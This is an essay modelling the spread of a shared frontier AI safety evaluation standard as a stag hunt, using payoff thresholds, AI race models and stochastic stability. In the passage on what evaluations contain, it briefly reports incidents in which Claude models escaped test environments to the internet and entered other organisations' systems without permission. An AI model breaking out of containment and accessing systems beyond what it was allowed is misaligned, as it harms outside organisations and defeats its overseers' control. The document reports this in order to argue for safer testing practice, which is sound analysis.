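# Stochastic stability in the stag hunt as a model of how a shared AI safety evaluation standard spreads

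## The stag hunt, and what it would mean to share an evaluation standard

The stag hunt is a game, meaning a situation in which what one person gains depends partly on what other people choose. It has two stable outcomes, one better for everyone and one safer for a player who is unsure what the others will do. Philosophers and economists use it to study how people come to cooperate when nobody can make them, and why they often fail to. In 1993 the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob worked out what happens in the very long run to a group whose members play such a game repeatedly, adjust to one another and occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the group spends nearly all its time at the safer outcome, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

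Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may face a choice of this kind. Each tests its models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour largely in its own way. A common standard could serve them all better, since customers and governments could then compare the results and rely on them. But a company that adopts a standard nobody else uses bears the cost and may gain little. Whether the stag hunt describes this choice well depends on what the game assumes and what an evaluation standard consists of.

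### From Rousseau's hunters to four payoffs

In *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1755), Rousseau describes early hunters who go after a deer together. Each knows that he has to stay at his post, but when a hare runs within reach of one of them, he leaves to catch it. The John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* quotes an ending in which he hardly minds that his companions have lost their prey.

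As the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out, the story doesn't specify what a hare or a share of a deer is worth, or how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, settles these points by assumption. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. So the hare hunter gives up a possible gain to avoid risk, while the stag hunter's result depends on what the other does.

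People sometimes confuse the stag hunt with the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The difference matters for AI testing because a sceptic could say that every developer would like its rivals to run costly tests while it skips them. Skyrms shows how repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on, can expect 7.5 in total against a player of the same kind, while constant defection would bring only 7. Against a constant defector, this player can expect 4, but would get 5 by defecting from the start. The best choice now depends on the other player's strategy,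 which makes the game a stag hunt. (With a chance of repetition below 0.5 it remains a dilemma.) Developers release models repeatedly, so the sceptic's point doesn't settle the matter, though it is far from obvious that a company would punish a rival's lax testing by dropping its own tests.

For two AI companies, hunting stag becomes adopting the shared standard and hunting hare becomes keeping one's own tests. Four letters describe what a company gets, with Skyrms's numbers in brackets:

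| | The other company adopts | The other company keeps its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt the shared standard** | *a* (4) | *b* (0) |
| **Keep own tests** | *c* (3) | *d* (3) |

A pair of strategies is a strict Nash equilibrium if either player would do strictly worse by changing alone. It is a strict equilibrium for both companies to adopt the standard, because *a* is greater than *c* (4 against 3). It is also one for both to keep their own tests, because *d* is greater than *b* (3 against 0). In a third equilibrium, each company adopts with probability 3/4. This one isn't strict, because each company is indifferent between its two options and would lose nothing by switching.

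In a group of more than two companies, a convention is a state in which everyone plays the strategy from the same strict equilibrium. Here, either every company adopts the shared standard or every company keeps its own tests. No company gains by being the first to leave either convention, so showing that a common standard would be better for all does not by itself give any company a reason to adopt it.

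The equilibria can be ranked by payoff dominance or risk dominance, and in some stag hunts, including this one, the two rankings differ. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than the other. Joint adoption is payoff-dominant here because *a* is greater than *d* (4 against 3). The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy has the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. Adopting then brings 2 on average and keeping one's own tests brings 3, so keeping separate tests is risk-dominant.

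The second comparison usually sets *a* − *c* against *d* − *b*. The first difference is what a company loses by keeping its own tests when the other adopts, and the second is what it loses by adopting when the other doesn't. In Skyrms's hunt these are 1 and 3, so a company loses three times as much by trusting too much as by trusting too little. The payoff *c* appears in this comparison but not in the one for payoff dominance. If a company could profit from its rivals' shared standard without joining, *c* would rise and adoption would become riskier, even though joint adoption would be worth as much as before. For a group of ten companies with illustrative payoffs of *a* = 5, *b* = 0 and *c* = *d* = 3, the differences are 2 and 3, so own tests are again risk-dominant, but by less.

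Skyrms treats any reform of a society's rules as a stag hunt in which the status quo is the hare, and this fits a new testing standard well. The difficulty is getting from one convention to the other. Rational choice theory can identify the best choice for a player who already has a belief about the others, but it explains little about how that belief might change. Models in which strategies with higher payoffs spread do not explain the transition either, because when nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare has the highest payoff, and the group slides back. Adding a little chance lets the group switch to stag, but also lets it switch back, and in the long run it spends more time hunting hare. Skyrms thinks the theory needs enriching to explain why people in laboratory experiments will hunt stag even at some risk to themselves.

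### What a safety evaluation contains

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that a tester presents to a model. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, such as how far it could help with a cyberattack. Propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" more narrowly, for tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to tests of specific capabilities. Its examples include a user who asks for self-harm instructions and a user who means no harm but asks about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could be dangerous. A standard for frontier developers would have to cover both capability and propensity, so "safety evaluation"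 refers to both from here on.

Anthropic uses evaluation results to judge whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety research should look at. A threshold connects a score to a decision. Without one, a company could run every test in a standard and still do what it had already planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes capability thresholds as levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that trigger stronger protections once a model crosses them. Developers set these out in frontier safety frameworks, along with their plans for testing models and guarding them against theft.

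Outsiders also need a way to check. A developer can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help an attacker and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one way around this. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and METR will publish its assessments of the risks. Evaluators need both expertise and independence for this work. Anthropic's criteria for independence include, among other things, holding no equity in the company.

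Finally, incident reports tell other companies what went wrong. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes several from that year. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. In all of these, the danger came from the test itself, so a common standard would presumably have to specify how to run an evaluation safely as well as what to measure.

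### What would make it shared

A shared standard, as the term will serve here, has three ingredients: the same tests, the same reporting, and results that others accept.

Testers can use the same tests without treating every model identically. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, they should always use the same scoring criteria and the same graders, since otherwise they are comparing graders rather than models. But prompts and settings may need to vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the abilities of another. Tests can also become less useful over time, a complication with no counterpart in the stag hunt. A model trained on the test questions may score higher than it deserves, and a test no longer distinguishes the best models once they all do well on it. Testers therefore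 keep some questions private and have to replace old tests. A company that adopts the standard is accepting whoever chooses the next tests, as well as the tests it can read beforehand.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state which risk they are testing for and what kind of use the test represents, since a result for a typical user reveals little about what a skilled malicious user could do. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian advice as a case for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators hold back details about weapons, cyberattacks or ways past a model's safeguards. Even when two companies follow the same reporting rules, outsiders may therefore be unable to repeat either company's tests.

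A customer, a government or another developer accepts a test result when it relies on the result without running the test again. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, sees outside assessments partly as a way to confirm a company's claims and partly as a source of independent methods and added expertise. Acceptance could also make the situation a stag hunt. If a company's only benefit from a test were learning about its own model, it would get that benefit whatever its rivals did, and *a* would equal *b*. The gap between them comes from comparison and recognition, which both grow with the number of companies that use the standard.

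A common scoreboard differs from a shared standard because an outside firm can apply the same tests to many models without any developer adopting anything. Artificial Analysis launched a safety index in December 2026, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), that combines four public evaluations with one of its own and measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) had done something similar in *HELM Safety*, with five benchmarks and 24 models, to remedy a lack of standardisation. By a count they cite, researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models used only 12 as of March 2024. Such indexes can make a shared standard easier to agree on, but they don't commit a company to a threshold or expose it to the risk of adopting one alone.

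Companies can have similar documents without sharing a standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found many similarities among developers' frameworks, but also differences in how they define thresholds, how often they test and how wide a safety margin they leave. "Below the threshold" can therefore mean different things at different companies, so in the game these companies still count as keeping their own tests.

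### Who could adopt it

The players in the game are the few frontier developers. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, that four more joined later, and that twelve had published one. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives a stricter count, naming five leading companies with new or fuller frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Ten is between these counts and is a reasonable figure for an example.

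The number of players matters to the theory. Skyrms recalls David Hume's remark that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow, whereas a thousand people could hardly manage it. Frontier developers are much closer in number to the two neighbours. They can meet and talk, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body of their own, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A model of mistakes in a large anonymous crowd may therefore fit them badly.

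Other organisations can also adopt a standard, but in a different role. Outside evaluators such as METR decide which tests to run, governments decide which results count for their own purposes, and businesses that buy AI decide what evidence to ask for. Ten members (nine countries and the European Union) already work together on evaluation methods through the international network, though its advice so far deals mostly with automated capability tests and does not cover propensity tests. It seems best to treat all of these organisations as influences on the payoffs. For example, if large customers insisted on results from the shared standard, *d* would fall, and keeping one's own tests would be less safe.

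### Two questions about the standard

The first question is whether the theory predicts that such a group will settle on the shared standard or on each company using its own tests. If the payoffs resemble those above, risk dominance suggests that companies will use their own tests, but the answer also depends on how they revise their choices, what kinds of mistakes they make, and whether the long run arrives soon enough to matter to them.

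The second is whether an evaluation standard tips as a technology standard does. A technology standard tips when each new user makes it more attractive to the next, until the remaining users follow without further persuasion. Users of a plug or a file format find out at once whether it works with everyone else's. An evaluation standard can't be confirmed so quickly, because its value depends on other people believing that the company ran the tests properly and acted on the results. Financial audits and product certification may be closer comparisons. Brundage (2026) notes that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, so people have less evidence for that belief.

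Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved a result about games, which Skyrms used to think about the social contract. Applying it to AI evaluations requires combining their theory with separate research on how standards spread and how developers test their models. It is a hypothesis that these developers fit the theorem's assumptions, starting with the four payoffs.

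## Writing down the adoption game and checking that it is a stag hunt

Each of the four payoffs is the sum of everything a company gains and loses under one combination of choices, so a modeller has to decide what to include before picking any numbers. From here on, the running example is the group of ten developers with the illustrative payoffs *a* = 5, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 3.

### From costs and benefits to payoffs

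Suppose a company's payoff is 3 when every developer keeps its own tests. If it switches to the shared standard alone, it has to run extra tests, delay a release until the results are in, and disclose findings that may help a rival or embarrass the company. If each of these lowers its payoff by 1, *b* is 0. The delay can be long. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, according to a post by its chief executive, Zuckerberg (2026).

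In return, the company gets comparability and recognition, whose value depends on whether the others adopt too. If comparability is worth 2 and recognition is worth 3 once everyone has adopted, *a* is 5.

The last payoff, *c*, goes to a company that keeps its own tests while the others adopt. It avoids the costs of adopting and forgoes the benefits, so it again gets 3. It could also free-ride on the others' care, winning customers by releasing a model while its rivals are still testing theirs, and benefiting from a lower risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. The example sets both gains at zero.

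Only a company that stays out can profit from releasing early, so that gain raises *c* but not *a*. A lower risk of accidents benefits everyone, including adopters, so it raises both. If it is worth 2, *a* becomes 7 and *c* becomes 5, and the difference between them stays the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly that, in the race to build artificial general intelligence, a catastrophe that would hit every competitor cancels out of each competitor's decision, so the race goes on. By the same logic, a company could believe that a common standard would make the world much safer and still have no reason of its own to adopt it. But the cancellation is exact only if the company's own conduct doesn't affect the risk, and with ten developers it might affect it considerably.

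Now let *x* be the share of the other companies that adopt. If customers and regulators compare a company with each of the others equally often, adopting earns it *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*) on average, and keeping its own tests earns it *cx* + *d*(1 − *x*). Adopting is better when

*x* > (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold, which here is 3 / (2 + 3) = 0.6. Each company plays against nine others, and 0.6 of nine is 5.4, so at least six of them have to adopt before adopting gives it a higher payoff. If five others adopt, an adopter gets 25/9, or about 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get from its own tests. If six do, it gets about 3.3.

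Own tests are risk-dominant exactly when the threshold is above one half. The threshold is the cost of adopting divided by the difference between the shared benefit and whatever a company could gain by staying out while the others adopt. Here it is 3 / (5 − 0) = 0.6.

### One changed number, another game

| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Best choice if the others adopt | Best choice if the others keep their own tests | Game |
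|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 3, 3 | Adopt (5 against 3) | Own tests (3 against 0) | Stag hunt, threshold 0.6 |
| 5, 0, 4, 3 | Adopt (5 against 4) | Own tests (3 against 0) | Stag hunt, threshold 0.75 |
| 5, 0, 6, 3 | Own tests (6 against 5) | Own tests (3 against 0) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 4, 3, 3 | Adopt (5 against 3) | Adopt (4 against 3) | Adoption always best |

If a company gains 1 by releasing early while its rivals test, *c* is 4 and the game is still a stag hunt, though adoption is harder to establish. If it gains 3, *c* is 6 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. All ten companies would still prefer joint adoption to separate tests (5 against 3), but each would leave the standard even if the other nine stayed. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.5, which no share of adopters can reach. Stochastic stability adds little in this case because the game has only one convention.

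In the last row, a company gets most of the benefit without waiting for others to adopt the standard. For example, a government might accept results from the shared tests even if only one company submits them. If the company gets four of the five units of benefit this way, *b* is 4 and the threshold falls below zero. There is again only one convention, this time the shared standard.

To tell which game the companies are playing, modellers therefore need to know whether each company would leave a standard that all its rivals use and whether it would adopt one that none of them uses. In a stag hunt, the answer to both questions is no.

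The four payoffs leave out the possibility that the companies disagree about which standard to share. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle strategic situations, matches the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt and capability races with the prisoner's dilemma. But it matches standard-setting with games of pure coordination and with the battle of the sexes, in which the players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement. Suppose two companies each have a test suite, and each earns 5 if both use its own suite, 4 if both use the other's, and nothing if they differ. Their problem is disagreement about whose tests to use, not lack of trust, and each may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. The running example assumes that the companies have already settled this, which is a strong assumption to make about rivals.

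### When the gains don't arrive evenly

The threshold of 0.6 also depends on how the benefit grows with the number of adopters. In the example, each additional adopter adds the same benefit, 5/9, for a company that has already joined. This is plausible for comparability, since every new adopter gives customers one more product to compare. But the benefit from recognition may well arrive all at once, because a regulator either accepts a set of tests or doesn't.

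In an extreme case, an adopter gets 0 until eight of the other nine companies have adopted, and 5 from then on. The payoffs at the two ends are unchanged and both conventions are still stable, but the threshold rises from six other companies to eight. A company that joined alongside six others would have earned 3.3 under the even assumption and now earns nothing. A jump in the benefit can also lower the threshold. If a regulator recognised the tests once a company and three others used them, and recognition brought the full benefit, the threshold would fall to three.

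So two modellers could agree on all four payoffs and still disagree about how hard it is to start adoption of the standard. It seems worth asking regulators and large customers at what point they would start to rely on the results, since the answer could matter more than whether *a* is 5 or 6.

### Ethics guidelines as a social dilemma

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses a model with a jump of this kind to study when AI researchers will follow voluntary ethics guidelines. It describes the problem as a social dilemma, in which nobody has an individual incentive to cooperate although everyone would be better off if all did. The model divides 100 people into groups of up to 20, which could be laboratories or university departments. Everyone starts with an endowment of 1. Those who cooperate give up a fraction of it, because following the guidelines takes time and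 may rule out lucrative projects. If enough members of a group cooperate, everyone in the group keeps what they have left; otherwise, with some probability, everyone in it loses part of their endowment, whether they cooperated or not.

Suppose a group of ten needs five cooperators, cooperating costs 0.1, and each member expects to lose 0.5 if the group fails. Someone who sees four others cooperating gets 0.9 by joining them and 0.5 by refusing, so joining is better. Someone who sees five others gets 0.9 by joining and 1 by refusing, because the group succeeds anyway. With only three others, the group fails either way, so refusing is again better. Cooperating is better only for the person who completes the quorum, so the group can sustain a mixture of cooperators and free-riders but not a convention that everyone follows. If the group needs all ten to cooperate, however, the game becomes a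 stag hunt.

LaCroix and Mohseni then let people compare themselves with a randomly chosen other person and copy whoever seems to do better, with an error rate of 0.1. They calculated where the population would spend its time in the long run, and got four kinds of result depending on the parameters. Defection can be the only stable state, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Defection and a mixed state can both be stable, with the population spending most of its time near defection in some cases and near the mixed state in others. In rare cases everyone cooperates. Cooperation does better when cooperators give up little, when people expect failure to be likely and to do serious harm, and when groups are small. In a group of one, a cooperator guarantees success, while in a very large group one person hardly affects the outcome and defectors keep what cooperators give up. A demanding quorum also hurts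 cooperation, because even if the mixed state is still stable, the population may almost never reach it and stay there.

LaCroix and Mohseni's payoffs suit some benefits of an evaluation standard better than others. If the main benefit is avoiding a disaster, even developers that skip the tests receive it, so the free-riders in their model are realistic. If the main benefit is recognition, a regulator can withhold it from companies that haven't run the tests, so the running example fits better. In their model, cooperation spreads when people copy other groups that they see succeeding, but the frontier developers form something like a single group and have no second industry to watch. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses that need testing against evidence.

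### A race in which time decides

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competition more directly. Two teams develop AI over many rounds, sharing a market worth 4 each round in proportion to their speed. At the end, the winner takes a prize of 10,000. A safe team pays 1 per round for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but it risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. It also earns nothing in any round in which an outsider discovers that it is unsafe. A team may be always safe, always unsafe, or safe in the first round and then copy its opponent's previous move. The population has 100 teams, which tend to imitate those that earn more.

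The outcome depends on the length of the race. When the prize is close, for example 100 rounds away, it outweighs anything a team can earn along the way. Han and colleagues found that all teams would then be better off safe if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of an unsafe team, but that safe conduct prevails only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. They call the range between the boundaries the dilemma zone, where teams would do better if all were safe but end up unsafe.

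This zone contains two different games. If we ignore the small income from each round and leave out the teams that copy their opponents, we can set *a*, each team's share of the prize when both are safe, to 1. A safe team facing an unsafe one loses the race, so *b* is 0. If *p* is the risk of a setback, an unsafe team expects *c* = 3(1 − *p*) against a safe team and *d* = 1.5(1 − *p*) against another unsafe one. With a risk between 0.33 and 0.67, *c* is greater than *a*, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.67 it is a stag hunt, in which unsafe conduct is risk-dominant up to 0.78 and safe conduct is risk-dominant beyond that. A team that knew for certain that its rival would be safe would therefore still cut corners at a risk of 0.5, but would be safe too at 0.7.

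When the prize is very far off, the income from each round matters more and safe conduct does much better. In a race of a million rounds, with a setback risk of 0.6 and a 10 per cent chance per round of catching an unsafe team, their formulas give a safe team 1 per round against another safe team and 0.84 against an unsafe one, leaving out the distant prize. An unsafe team gets about 0.86 against a safe team and 0.79 against another unsafe one, so safe conduct is best whatever the other team does. With no chance of detection, a safe team gets 1 and 0.6 against the same two opponents, and an unsafe team gets 0.96 and 0.8. That is a stag hunt with a high threshold, so fairly weak monitoring is enough to change the game here.

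More competitors make things worse. In a short race with several teams, Han and colleagues found that the dilemma zone grows and the zone in which safe conduct prevails disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team cuts corners and wins. Ten frontier developers would therefore have a harder time than two. (In a later overview, Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, reports that voluntary but binding agreements, with sanctions only for those who break them, can lead to good outcomes without over-regulation.)

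These results don't carry over directly, because a company that keeps its own tests isn't necessarily unsafe and may test more carefully than the standard requires. The race affects the adoption game mainly through *c*, because the advantage of being first makes it profitable to release while others are still testing. If the companies believe that a decisive prize is a few model generations away, *c* could easily exceed 5. If they expect to compete for customers for decades, a delay of some weeks matters little, and 3 looks more reasonable.

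Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this race online, with a prize for the faster player, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. They set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Their preregistered prediction that unsafe choices would be less common at 90 than at 60 per cent failed. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and also when they had fallen behind. Although the unsafe choice paid more in every round, this looks more like the conditional behaviour of a stag hunt than like cutting corners whatever the other player does. However, the analysis of opponents' behaviour was exploratory, and members of the public playing for small stakes may not behave like the managers of an AI company.

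### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Some authors think even the most dangerous part of the race is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers two states that could race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and concludes that the danger of the technology puts them in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

The argument depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely it is. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the winner and a catastrophe is worth −9 to everyone, compared with a world in which nobody builds the technology. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, a state that builds alone can expect (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 0.1. Above that point, it prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If the other builds, holding back gives up the chance of winning without removing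 the danger, so building is better. Below 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments with the same values could therefore be playing different games because they disagree about the risk.

This seems to contradict *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, according to which the danger cancels out. The disagreement is about whether a player can prevent the catastrophe by holding back. If the other side will build the system regardless, the danger is the same whatever the player does and cancels out, but it still matters if both would stop. A third model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows both results. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises as the leader's technology gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Under some parameters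 both firms always race, but that range shrinks if they take some of society's losses into account.

None of these models is about evaluation standards, and adopting a common standard requires less sacrifice than pausing. A company that adopts one gives up some weeks and some secrecy but stays in the race. It therefore loses less if others don't adopt the standard, so *b* is probably closer to *d* than it would be in a game about pausing. The difference also weakens the case that the game is a stag hunt, because the danger that would make a state hold back may not feel real to a company deciding which tests to run.

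### What the companies say about their rivals

Developers have published some of their own conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but required it to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some protections lose much of their value unless the whole field applies them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic's policy in the same year allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. Its February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

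Taken at face value, these clauses describe a stag hunt, in which a company has strong safeguards if the others do and may have weaker ones if they don't. The clauses suggest that *d* is greater than *b*, because the companies don't want to bear the cost alone, but they are much weaker evidence that *a* is greater than *c*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it will be careful if they are, and it could publish the same clause and then weaken its safeguards even if they kept theirs. The clauses also concern safeguards, which may cost far more than tests.

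Public appeals for a slowdown don't show that the game is a stag hunt. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They presumably think a joint slowdown would be better than a race, but players would also prefer joint restraint to a race in a prisoner's dilemma.

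Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, and his view implies a different game. On 15 September he argued that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). He wrote that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". Later that week he told a journalist that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" and that each company should take the time it needs when it sees problems. Stern (2026), in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, interpreted this to mean that every AI company can police itself.

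If Zuckerberg is right about the incentives, a company benefits from being careful whatever the others do, as in the last row of the table. Meta's delay of Muse is an example, since by his account the company didn't wait for anyone else to do the same. But he was rejecting a coordinated slowdown, not a common set of tests, and a company can be careful without adopting a shared standard. In the same post he called the use of independent evaluators best practice and wished for a larger and more diverse range of them. That is compatible with *b* = 4, if a company gains more from outside tests than it spends on them. It is equally compatible with a company getting everything it needs from its own tests and its own choice of evaluators, so that sharing a standard adds nothing. In that case *a* would be no greater than *d*, and the game would not be a stag hunt.

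The incentives Zuckerberg cites also work better for some harms than for others. Customers notice when an agent ignores their instructions, and they can leave. They are less able to notice that a model could help someone build a weapon, and the victims of such an attack may never have been customers. Liability can cover harm to those victims too, but it can be slow. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media could do to children. A sum like that gives a company a strong reason to be careful if it expects that a court could trace the harm to it and that it would still exist to pay. Neither is certain for catastrophic risks, so Zuckerberg's argument is more convincing for tests of everyday reliability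 than for the dangerous-capability tests that a frontier standard would have to include.

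## Working out which convention survives rare errors

Suppose the ten developers are in a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 3. Both conventions are then stable, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one the group will follow. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) let players keep making occasional errors indefinitely and asked how much time the group would spend in each convention.

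### Ten students and two computer systems

"Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games" opens with the example of a dormitory of ten students, each of whom uses one of two computer systems. Students who meet can work together only if their systems match. Each gets 2 if both use the better system, 1 if both use the worse one, and 0 if their systems differ. Now and then a student gets a chance to change systems and picks whichever is worth more given what the others currently use.

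If four students use the better system, each of them has three fellow users among the other nine students and earns 6/9 on average. The six users of the worse system have five fellow users each and earn 5/9, so the better system gains users until everyone has it. If only three students use the better system, they earn 4/9 each on average while the others earn 6/9, so it loses users until no one has it. So far the outcome depends only on how many students started with each system.

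Students occasionally make errors, which here means that a student changes systems for no good reason, or moves out and is replaced by a newcomer with the other kind of computer. If all ten students use the worse system, four errors in the same period are enough to tip the dormitory to the better one, but once all ten use the better system, tipping them back takes seven. Seven errors are far less likely than four, and the gap widens as errors become rarer. If each student errs with probability 1/10, four particular students all err one time in 10,000, and seven particular students one time in 10 million. With a probability of 1/100, this falls to one time in 100 million for the four and one in 100 trillion for the seven. In the long run, the dormitory therefore spends nearly all its time with the better system.

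### Inertia, myopia and error

The general model rests on three hypotheses about behaviour. Inertia means players don't all react instantly, perhaps because changing is costly, so the current pattern of choices is a fairly good guide to the next one. Myopia means a player who does reconsider chooses the strategy that has the highest payoff against the current pattern, without considering how others will respond. (A company that adopted the shared standard at a loss to bring others along would not be myopic.) Error means each player has a small probability, ε, of changing strategy for reasons outside the model. An AI company might do so because it hired a new head of safety with different views, ran an experiment, or misjudged what rivals were doing.

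*Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1998) restates the model as a stag hunt among workers who choose high or low effort. Each period has two phases. In the learning phase, some workers move to the strategy that currently has the higher payoff. In the experimentation phase, each worker independently switches strategy with probability ε.

With two strategies and interchangeable players, one number describes the whole group. Let *N* be the number of companies and *z* the number that use the shared standard. An adopter deals with *z* − 1 other adopters and *N* − *z* companies that keep their own tests, so it earns

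[*a*(*z* − 1) + *b*(*N* − *z*)] / (*N* − 1).

A company that keeps its own tests deals with *z* adopters and *N* − *z* − 1 companies like itself, so it earns

[*cz* + *d*(*N* − *z* − 1)] / (*N* − 1).

The subtracted ones are there because no company deals with itself. They matter little in a crowd, but they do matter among ten. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the critical number of adopters:

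*z*\* = [*N*(*d* − *b*) + *a* − *d*] / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

Kandori and colleagues require only that the revision rule increase the share of the population using the strategy with the higher payoff. When *z* is above *z*\*, the learning phase must add adopters until everyone has adopted, and when *z* is below *z*\*, it must remove them until none is left. The theorem holds however many periods this takes.

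The process is a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. Without errors, the chain gets stuck at *z* = 0 or *z* = *N*, depending on where it starts. Errors let the group move from any state to any other in a single period, because any set of companies might err together. A chain with this property has exactly one long-run distribution, so the share of time the group spends in each state approaches a value that does not depend on the starting point. The stochastically stable states are those whose share does not fall to zero as ε shrinks towards zero.

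### Why one jump is cheaper than a climb

We can find the conventions that survive rare errors by counting errors, without working out the whole long-run distribution. The resistance of a move is the smallest number of errors it needs, so a move that the revision rule produces by itself has zero resistance.

Suppose a group has six players, the size Kandori and colleagues use in a figure, and a new strategy needs three users before it starts to grow. If three players err in the same period, the strategy reaches that threshold, and the rest switch without further errors. Getting there gradually takes more errors. If one player errs, that player sees in the next learning phase that the old strategy has a higher payoff and switches back. Reaching two users then takes two new errors. If both of those players also switch back, reaching three users takes three more, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6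 errors.

When players learn more slowly, the climb takes fewer errors. If only one player goes back in each period, it takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. But the climb can never take fewer errors than the jump, because inside the old convention's basin of attraction, learning only removes users of the new strategy, and somebody has to err again to replace each one. This is why the theorem can ignore the speed of learning.

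To turn the number of errors needed to switch conventions into shares of time, the proof uses a method that Freidlin and Wentzell developed for systems under random disturbance. Each drawing for a given state has one arrow out of every other state, placed so that following the arrows always leads to the given state. The share of time that the chain spends in that state is proportional to a sum over all such drawings, where each drawing contributes the product of the probabilities of its moves. When errors are very rare, only the drawings with the fewest errors matter. Almost all the arrows in such a drawing follow the revision rule and require no errors. The exception is the arrow that leaves the rival convention, where the revision rule would keep everyone in place. The chain therefore spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes fewer errors to reach from the other.

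### Theorem 3 and its two corollaries

Theorem 3 puts this in terms of the critical number. As errors become arbitrarily rare, the share of time with everyone on the shared standard approaches one if *z*\* is below *N*/2, and the share with everyone on their own tests approaches one if *z*\* is above *N*/2. (In a group with an odd number of members, rounding can produce a tie when *z*\* lies very close to half. That can't happen with ten unless *z*\* is exactly five.)

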